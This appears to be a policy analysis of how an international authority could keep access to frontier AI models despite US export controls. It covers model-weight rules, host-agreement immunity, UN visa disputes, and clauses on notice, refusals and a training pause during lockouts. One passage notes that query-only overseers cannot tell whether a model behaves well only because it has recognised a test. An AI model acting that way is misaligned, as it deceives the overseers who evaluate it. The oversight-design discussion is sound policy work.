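A foreign-direct-product rule applies US law to items made abroad with US technology or equipment. BIS wrote one for model weights, § 734.9(l), to accompany the now-repealed entry 4E091. The rule treated a data centre as a factory and the weights as its product. It applied if the data centre, or an essential component of it, was an advanced chip or computer subject to the EAR.

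For example, a Norwegian lab might have trained a model above the threshold in Oslo, using its own engineers and data but US-designed chips. The weights would have been subject to the EAR wherever they went, and so would any version that another lab fine-tuned. Switching to chips designed in Europe might not have freed the model from US control, because under § 734.9(h) an advanced AI chip made abroad is itself subject to the EAR if the factory relied on certain equipment derived from US technology.

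BIS could revive the rule on weights by writing a new list entry. It can also tell a company by individual notice, under section 734.9(a)(3), that its foreign-made items are subject to the EAR. The notice must be based on one of the section's existing rules, so a notice alone would probably not be enough to control the weights in Oslo.

The rule on chips gives the United States more durable influence. A host that needs thousands of new chips may need US approval to buy them, and Washington could make its approval conditional on a say over who sees the resulting models.

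### Mixtures of US and foreign technology

Under § 734.4, foreign software that contains controlled US code falls outside the EAR if that code makes up no more than a set share of the software's value, normally 25 percent, or 10 percent if the software is going to a country in Group E:1 or E:2, such as Iran. The same limits apply to foreign technology mixed with US technology, but the owner must first report its calculation to BIS and wait 30 days.

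Suppose US source code that would need a licence for any of the countries concerned makes up 15 percent of the value of the London lab's training software. The lab can show the software to the Brazilian and the Chinese engineer without US permission, because the 25 percent limit applies to both. The same limit applies to the French-Iranian, whose French citizenship is the more recent. If the Iranian citizenship were the more recent, the 10 percent limit would apply and the lab would need a US licence.

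The exclusion covers only the mixture, so the US code would still be subject to the EAR if the lab shared it on its own. The exclusion also doesn't apply to some sensitive items. For instance, foreign encryption technology stays under US law if it contains any amount of listed US encryption technology.

These shares are hard to calculate for AI. If the London lab fine-tunes a US model, most of the result's value may come from the original weights, but neither model has a ready market price. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepts estimates based on comparable prices or production costs. If the original were estimated at £900 million and the finished model at £1 billion, the US share would be 90 percent, far above either limit.

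US content counts toward the US share only if it needs a licence for the destination, and BIS tells exporters to ignore the end-use controls in part 744 when deciding which content does. The June 2026 order relied partly on one of those controls, § 744.22. A control based on that section alone would therefore not raise the US share, although one based on ECRA might.

### The ten overseers in each host state

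The table assumes that the host's own lab built the model, that the host has listed it, that the model contains nothing subject to US law, and that nobody intends to use the technology for weapons. It includes the United States for comparison.

| Host | What decides whether a licence is needed | Staff who need one | How the authority might reduce the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Latest citizenship or permanent residence | 6 | A new licence exception |
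| Britain | The recipient's location | 0 while in Britain | Not needed |
| European Union | The recipient's location | 0 while in the EU | Not needed |
| Japan, if the authority is a treaty body | The authority's own status | All 10 | Incorporate in Japan |
| Japan, if the authority is a Japanese company | Foreign influence over the recipient | Probably 1, the Canadian | Hire the Canadian directly |
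| Australia | Citizenship or residence in a trusted country | 2, the Brazilian and the Chinese engineer | Security clearances or a treaty provision |
| China | Whether a Chinese person or body supplies a foreign one | At least 9 | Licences |

For a controlled US model, the London authority would need the same US permissions as the one in The Hague. Britain's looser rules would not help the Brazilian, the Chinese engineer or the French-Iranian pass the US tests.

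### What a host might lose by having looser rules

Britain's approach leaves a security gap. British export controls apply to people in Britain and, in limited circumstances, to British persons abroad. A Chinese engineer could lawfully spend a year studying a listed model in London, memorise how the lab trained it and explain the method after moving back to Beijing, when the controls would no longer apply to the engineer. Britain would have to rely on vetting before the engineer started, or on other laws that protect secrets.

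Looser rules could also reduce a host's influence in Washington, because BIS may be reluctant to license a model for a country that lets anyone on its soil study it. Australia's reforms offer some support for this concern, since Australia joined a licence-free trade arrangement with Britain and the United States on the day its new offence took effect. Defence Export Controls says the arrangement covers 80 percent of US defence exports to Australia that are subject to the EAR. But Britain joined the same arrangement without a deemed-export rule, so a host evidently does not need one to earn US trust.

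The June 2026 order has made some allies less willing to rely on that trust. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that a group of companies including BAE Systems plans to design a "fully sovereign" British frontier model, while the European Commission has proposed measures to strengthen Europe's own AI infrastructure. If these efforts succeed, overseers in Britain or the EU could inspect a frontier model with far fewer nationality restrictions.

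Others doubt that they will. In a white paper described in the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski argue that Britain cannot realistically compete head-to-head with the United States and China. They recommend running foreign frontier models on local machines as protection against a "foreign kill switch". A local copy would keep working if the US lab closed its online service, which would help overseers in the middle of an investigation. But it would still be subject to US law, so staff who kept using it after BIS withdrew permission could face penalties. It would also do little to help them check the lab's next model.

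A future US order could be harder on foreign hosts than the last one. In June Anthropic had to shut out its American customers as well, so they had a reason to want the order lifted. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it can collect data on citizenship and nationality. If labs can separate foreign users from Americans, an order against foreigners could last longer, because it would inconvenience fewer people in the United States.

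The EU's AI Act gives it influence over labs that doesn't depend on export law. Under Articles 91 and 92, RUSI explains, the EU's AI Office can demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them, or appoint independent experts to do so. A safety authority in The Hague might carry out some of that work. But labs are reluctant to give a regulator access, and the EU's code of practice asks for "appropriate access" without defining it. A US lab could also reply that US law forbids it to show the model to foreigners, in which case it would have to disobey either the US or the EU.

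## Securing access in the host agreement and planning for a refusal

International organisations usually sign a host agreement, a treaty with the government of the country where they work. The standard terms would keep US officials out of a safety authority's offices and files, but they would not allow a lab to show the Briton a controlled model. The authority could ask for stronger terms, but the United Nations' experience in New York suggests that a host that strongly objects can break them with few consequences. The authority therefore also needs a plan for working without its foreign staff.

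### What immunity covers

The standard terms follow a convention that the United Nations (1946) adopted for itself. Nobody can take the organisation to court unless it waives its immunity. Officials may not search its premises or seize its property, and its archives, including any document it holds for someone else, are inviolable. Its staff are immune from legal process for what they say, write and do in their official capacity, and are exempt from immigration restrictions. A new authority would need its own treaty but would probably copy these terms.

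None of them removes the need for an export licence, because the lab must get one. Suppose an engineer in California shows the Briton controlled source code without a licence. Prosecutors could not charge the Briton for reading it, and BIS could not seize the Briton's notes. But BIS could fine the lab, and prosecutors could charge the engineer if the violation was wilful, so the lab would withhold the code.

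Section 7 of the convention lifts export restrictions on articles that the UN itself imports or exports for its official use. In a deemed export, however, the lab is the exporter, and an engineer's explanation would be hard to call an "article". The section might still help the authority send its own test equipment abroad.

Immunity can make access harder to get. If the host can't search the authority's archives, it can't check what the staff have copied, which gives its officials a reason to stop the lab from handing anything over. Under the convention, the UN Secretary-General must waive an official's immunity when it would impede justice and a waiver would not harm the organisation. But the organisation makes that judgement itself, so the rule may not reassure a suspicious host.

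### How a treaty ranks against export law

The host agreement could go further and authorise the lab to show its models to the authority's staff. Whether this would bind BIS depends on how the US government makes the agreement. The table follows the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* (2023).

| Form of agreement | Who must approve it | Effect on ECRA |
|---|---|---|
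| Self-executing treaty, which courts can apply directly | The president and two-thirds of the Senate | Equal rank; the later of the two prevails |
| Non-self-executing treaty | The president and two-thirds of the Senate | None until Congress passes a statute to carry it out |
| Congressional-executive agreement | The president and majorities in both houses | Equal rank; the later prevails, if courts can apply the agreement |
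| Sole executive agreement | The president | Probably gives way to ECRA, because Congress has power over foreign trade |
| Non-binding arrangement | The executive branch | None |

ECRA dates from 2018, so a self-executing treaty made in 2027 would prevail where they conflicted. But if Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act in 2028, that act could prevail over the treaty. The treaty's drafters could state that it is self-executing, though the Senate can approve it on the condition that it is not. The United States would still be bound under international law to keep its promises to the other members, but a lab could not rely on those promises to ignore BIS.

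A president who needs to act quickly could sign a sole executive agreement and have BIS write a matching licence exception, like the one drafted earlier. This would not conflict with ECRA, because BIS can already make exceptions. But a later president could end the agreement without asking Congress, and BIS could withdraw the exception.

Congress can slow such a withdrawal. When it approved US membership of the World Health Organization in 1948, it provided for a year's notice before any withdrawal. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Trump administration announced a withdrawal in 2020 and the Biden administration cancelled it before the year was up. The United States gave notice again in 2025, so a notice period doesn't guarantee that a country will stay. But a year would give an authority time to finish its current tests and warn its members.

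The safest legal basis would therefore be a statute that approves the agreement, amends ECRA by name and requires notice before withdrawal. Such a statute would be hard to pass, and courts would still give "great weight" to the executive branch's reading of the agreement, even though the executive branch might be trying to exclude the overseers.

### An office and a visa in 1988

The UN works in New York under the Headquarters Agreement, a treaty it made with the United States in 1947. In 1988 they had two disputes over the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), which the UN had invited to attend as an observer. The PLO kept its New York office, but its chairman did not get a visa.

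The dispute over the PLO's office began when Congress made it illegal for the organization to maintain one in the United States, "notwithstanding any provision of law to the contrary". The government sued to close the PLO's UN mission on the day the act took effect. Judge Edmund Palmieri let the mission stay. His ruling, reproduced in the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Relations with the Host Country*, held that a later statute overrides a treaty only if Congress clearly intended it to. The act mentioned neither the mission nor the Headquarters Agreement, and no member of Congress had said that the act would override the treaty. The government did not appeal.

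This rule would protect an authority from a broad new export law drafted without the authority in mind, but it would not stop a Congress determined to override the host agreement. Palmieri recalled an earlier case in which the Supreme Court had read a law against Chinese labourers narrowly to avoid breaking a treaty. Four years later Congress rewrote the law to rule out that reading, and the Court applied the new version.

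Palmieri also declined to make the United States arbitrate, holding that the decision belonged to the executive, even though the International Court of Justice had advised two months earlier that the Headquarters Agreement required arbitration. An authority can therefore expect little from an arbitration clause if the host refuses to take part.

The visa dispute followed in November, when Yasser Arafat, the PLO's chairman, applied for a visa to attend the General Assembly. Under the agreement, the United States must grant such visas "as promptly as possible", whatever its relations with the visitor's government. The State Department refused, citing the resolution by which Congress had approved the agreement. That resolution preserved the country's right "to safeguard its own security". The UN's legal counsel objected that the agreement contains no such reservation, and that even Congress's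 wording made an exception for the headquarters district and the route to it. The counsel's reply appears in the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Relations with the Host Country* (1988).

The UN General Assembly said the United States had violated the agreement by refusing Arafat a visa. The United States then rejected the Assembly's formal request for the visa, and 61 senators endorsed the decision, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). The Assembly moved to Geneva so that Arafat could speak there, according to the Lowy Institute. An authority could not get around a refusal by moving, because the lab and its computers would remain in the host state.

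The two disputes ended differently partly because of who had to act. The government wanted a court order to close the office, and its State Department had said that closing it would break the treaty. Officials only had to withhold a visa to keep Arafat out. An export licence works like a visa, since the lab can show overseers nothing until BIS agrees. Overseers' access would be more secure if they had it by default and the host had to take a formal step to end it.

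### Visa refusals since 1988

The United States refused a visa to Iran's choice of UN ambassador in 2014 and to Iran's foreign minister in 2020. In 2025 it refused or revoked visas for the whole Palestinian delegation of about 80 officials, and President Mahmoud Abbas spoke to the UN General Assembly by video.

The Trump administration again denied visas to a high-level Palestinian delegation in September 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration again denies visas for Palestinian delegation* (2026). The State Department's reasons included Palestinian legal action against Israel in international courts, which is a complaint about policy and unrelated to what the delegates might do in New York. A host could likewise turn away an overseer to punish the overseer's government.

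Officials sometimes keep a visitor out without refusing a visa, by delaying the decision until the meeting is over. In May 2026 Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, missed a Security Council meeting, and Iran blamed "visa issues". PassBlue (2026) reported that a UN spokesman did not know the exact reason. The host may also admit a leader but not the leader's staff. AFP's *US refuses visas for Iran UN delegation members* (2026) cites Iranian state media as saying that the United States had refused visas to part of President Masoud Pezeshkian's delegation, though Pezeshkian was due to attend.

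Arbitration was still not a working remedy in 2022, when Venezuela, speaking for a group of states, told a United Nations committee that arbitration seemed the only viable course.

These cases probably overstate the risk for overseers from allied countries, because most of the people refused represented governments in open dispute with Washington. In 1988 the United States described its refusals as "rare occasions". But a frontier model is far more sensitive than a speech. Overseers who live abroad also need visas to reach the lab, so the host agreement must cover both visas and export licences.

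### Standing permission and a deadline for objections

The most valuable clause would give the lab standing permission to show the authority's staff any model under review, including one that BIS later controls by letter. It would also protect the lab from penalties for relying on that permission. All ten staff could then keep working on the day a control took effect.

A host that signs the agreement this year would be agreeing to show foreigners models that nobody has built yet, including any that turn out next year to be good at breaking codes. The agreement could therefore let the host suspend access to one named model for up to 30 days if it gives written reasons. After that, only the authority's governing board could extend the suspension. The clause should also limit the total days of suspension in a year, because a host might try to suspend every new model in turn.

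The host would also want to vet each person before they start. The phrase "as promptly as possible" in the Headquarters Agreement sets no deadline, so officials can refuse someone by doing nothing. Under the draft licence exception, 30 days of silence would count as consent, so officials would have to issue any refusal within that time.

An overworked agency might refuse everyone it has not had time to check. A gentler version would let the new overseer query the model after 30 days and inspect its weights after 60, unless the host had objected by then. The authority would lose a month of weight inspection for each recruit, but the agency would have less reason to refuse as a precaution.

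### Refusing one person at a time

The host agreement could also adopt the draft exception's limits on refusals, under which the host state may refuse only named individuals, must give reasons, and must allow a replacement. A blanket ban like that of June 2026 would then break the agreement.

In 1953 the UN proposed a standard for such refusals. Dag Hammarskjöld, then Secretary-General, accepted that the United States could exclude someone if there was "clear and convincing evidence" that the person intended to use the visit as cover for activities against its security. The UN's legal counsel pointed out that the State Department, in refusing Arafat, did not allege that he would do anything of the kind in New York.

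Intelligence services will dislike this standard because they often have suspicions rather than proof, and explaining a suspicion can expose its source. The host could show its evidence to a small panel of security-cleared officials from other member states. That might work among close allies, but the United States would probably not show its evidence against a Chinese engineer to a panel that included a Chinese official.

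A limit on the number of refusals might be easier to agree on. If the host could exclude no more than two of the ten at any time, at least eight could always work. But the host might have good grounds to suspect three people, and it could use its two refusals on the most skilled. The authority should therefore have at least two people who can carry out each essential test, and the host should need new evidence to remove someone it has already accepted.

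The authority should also object in writing to every refusal it considers improper. In 1988 the United States argued that the UN had acquiesced in earlier refusals, and the UN's legal counsel had to deny it.

### Notice, and a pause during a lockout

The host agreement needs a clause that sets a fixed notice period, such as seven days, before an order barring staff from the models takes effect. Staff who know that an order is coming can finish a test, seal their recordings and warn the governing board. The June 2026 order took effect at once. A promise to consult is too weak by itself. US representatives had assured UN Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld that they would consult him about serious cases, but in 1988 the UN legal counsel complained that no consultation had taken place.

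The host will reply that seven days' warning also helps a spy. It could limit that risk by letting staff keep working in the secure room but not take anything out. Even if the authority instead kept the earlier limit of one gigabyte a day, a thief could take only seven gigabytes in a week, or 0.7 percent of a one-terabyte model. A week is still long enough to memorise a training method, so the host might insist on removing a particular person immediately when it has evidence against them.

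All these clauses depend on the host keeping its word. A pause clause would attach a serious penalty to breaking it. If too few overseers could inspect the models, the lab would have to stop large training runs and new releases until enough of them could. In the ten-person authority, the pause might begin after five working days in which fewer than six people could inspect the models.

A pause clause has costs, too:

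- **Repairs.** A lab may need to fix a dangerous fault during the lockout, as Anthropic did in June, so the clause should exempt safety repairs.
- **Sabotage.** A member government could nominate people it knows the host will refuse, in order to stall the lab. Counting only staff whom the host had previously accepted would prevent this.
- **Competition.** Rival labs would keep training during the pause. The host would feel this loss most, which is partly the point, but it might refuse to sign for the same reason.

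The host could also order the lab to ignore the pause. The kill switches in Forethought's plan offer some protection, and a pause clause would define when the founding governments could use them. But any government that shut down a data centre on American soil would risk a serious confrontation with the United States, so the threat to use the switches may not be credible.

### The host's case for keeping control

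Governments have a serious reason to resist all these clauses. They can argue that no responsible state would give up control by treaty over a technology that a single spy could steal. A spy could copy the files far faster than the state could renegotiate the treaty.

Events in December 2026 make this fear easier to understand. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had made unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some US intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work.

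Even a small risk for each person adds up. If each of the six foreign overseers has a 1-in-200 chance of passing on secrets in any year, the chance that at least one of them does so over five years is 1 − 0.995^30, or about 14 percent. For the most dangerous models, a host could reasonably find that too high.

But the lab's own staff present the same risk. If it employed 500 foreign engineers, each with the same 0.5 percent chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 1 − 0.995^500, or about 92 percent. Excluding six overseers would barely change that. The host can answer that an overseer sees more of the lab than most engineers do and works for foreign governments. Those are good reasons for closer vetting and limits on copying, but poor reasons for excluding every foreigner at once.

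The other members object in turn that a host is not really overseen if it can choose its overseers. If the United States could refuse anyone without giving a reason, it could keep the overseers who approved its lab's models and remove those who did not. Even without removals, an overseer who expected to lose access after a critical report might soften the report, and the other members would never know.

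The host has the police and the data centre, so it will always be able to lock overseers out in an emergency. The members can realistically ask that it pause training and releasing models while the overseers are locked out. This pause matters most of the clauses discussed here, because it lets the host protect its secrets but stops it from continuing this work without inspection.

### Requests that are not orders

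A host may not need an order to restrict access. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, writes that the US National Security Agency (NSA), the country's code-breaking agency, reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency.

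The facts are still in dispute. VandeHei wrote that the administration had asked for a pause but that it was unclear whether every lab had agreed. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). Nothing in these accounts suggests that the government used export law or that the team would have excluded foreigners.

Still, a request like this could shut out an authority. A lab that agreed to confine its most sensitive work to a few people the NSA trusted would probably leave out the Chinese engineer, and perhaps all ten overseers. There would be no licence to apply for and no order to challenge. VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

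The host agreement should therefore define a lockout by its effect, so that the pause clause applies whenever too few overseers can inspect a model, whatever the reason. If the clause applied only when BIS refused a licence or issued an order, a quiet request would not trigger it. The lab could also certify each week that the authority has full access to all its work. The authority would treat a missing certificate as a lockout, even if secrecy rules stopped the lab from explaining. This wouldn't catch a lab that lied, but a company may be much less willing to sign a false statement than to keep silent.

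### Working with four people

If the clauses fail and BIS refuses every licence, the authority still has three lawful ways to examine the model. It should prepare these before it needs them.

**A cell of host nationals.** The three Americans and the Indian permanent resident can inspect the weights and raw recordings on the lab's machines as deeply as before. But other governments may doubt their independence, since the host can offer them jobs, appeal to their loyalty or, in the Indian's case, threaten their residence. The authority can give them fixed terms and immunity for their official acts. It should also train them in every essential method.

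If BIS controls only the weights and related know-how, the other six can still test the model by querying it. They can look for dangerous answers, compare versions and try to defeat the safeguards without relying on anyone else's honesty. However, they can't tell whether the model behaves well only because it has recognised a test. They would also lose this access under an order like the one in June.

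**Tests by cleared colleagues.** One of the four cleared colleagues can run the other six's analyses on the weights and give them the scores. The six can develop their analyses on open models first. The method is slow. If an investigation has ten steps and each result determines the next, someone with direct access might finish in ten days, but relaying the work would take twenty if it added a day to each step.

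The relay also depends on honest reporting. Two of the four could run each analysis separately, and one of them should be the Indian permanent resident, so that no result rests on US citizens alone. The foreign staff could also hide checks with known answers among the real tests, which would probably expose frequent falsification but would probably miss a single false result. If a colleague falsified one result in ten and could not recognise any of 20 hidden checks, the chance of catching at least one false answer would be 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent. If the colleague falsified only one result out of 200, including the 20 checks, the chance would be 10 percent.

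### A decision that needs six sign-offs

Suppose the lab may not release a new model until six of the authority's technical staff have each inspected its weights and signed off on it.

| Situation | Can query the model | Can inspect the weights | Can six sign off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 10 | 10 | Yes, even if four object |
| Weights controlled, no licences | 10 | 4 | No, two short |
| An order like that of June 2026 | 4 | 4 | No, two short |

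Licences could solve the problem when BIS controls only the weights. By the earlier estimates, the Briton's and the Canadian's licences would arrive on day 34. That would bring the number of inspectors to exactly six, so a single objection would still block the release. The Japanese colleague's licence would arrive a day later, and the release could then go ahead despite one objection. If the allies' licences took 135 days instead, the lab would have to postpone a release planned for day 60.

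The lab would press for a lower threshold, perhaps 60 percent of those with access. That sounds fair because it matches six out of ten, but it would let the host reduce the number of signatures needed by locking people out. With only four people left, 60 percent is 2.4, so three signatures would be enough, and the three Americans could approve the model by themselves.

A better rule would keep the six signatures but require only three of the signers to have inspected the weights. The others could rely on their own queries and the results of the relay. If the weights were controlled, the four who could inspect them would need at least two foreign colleagues to sign. Under an order like the one in June, nobody could approve the release, and the lab would have a strong reason to ask the government to let the overseers back in.

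This works only if a release requires the authority's approval. If the lab could release the model unless six staff voted to stop it, the same order would leave only four people able to see a danger, too few to block the release even if they all agreed.
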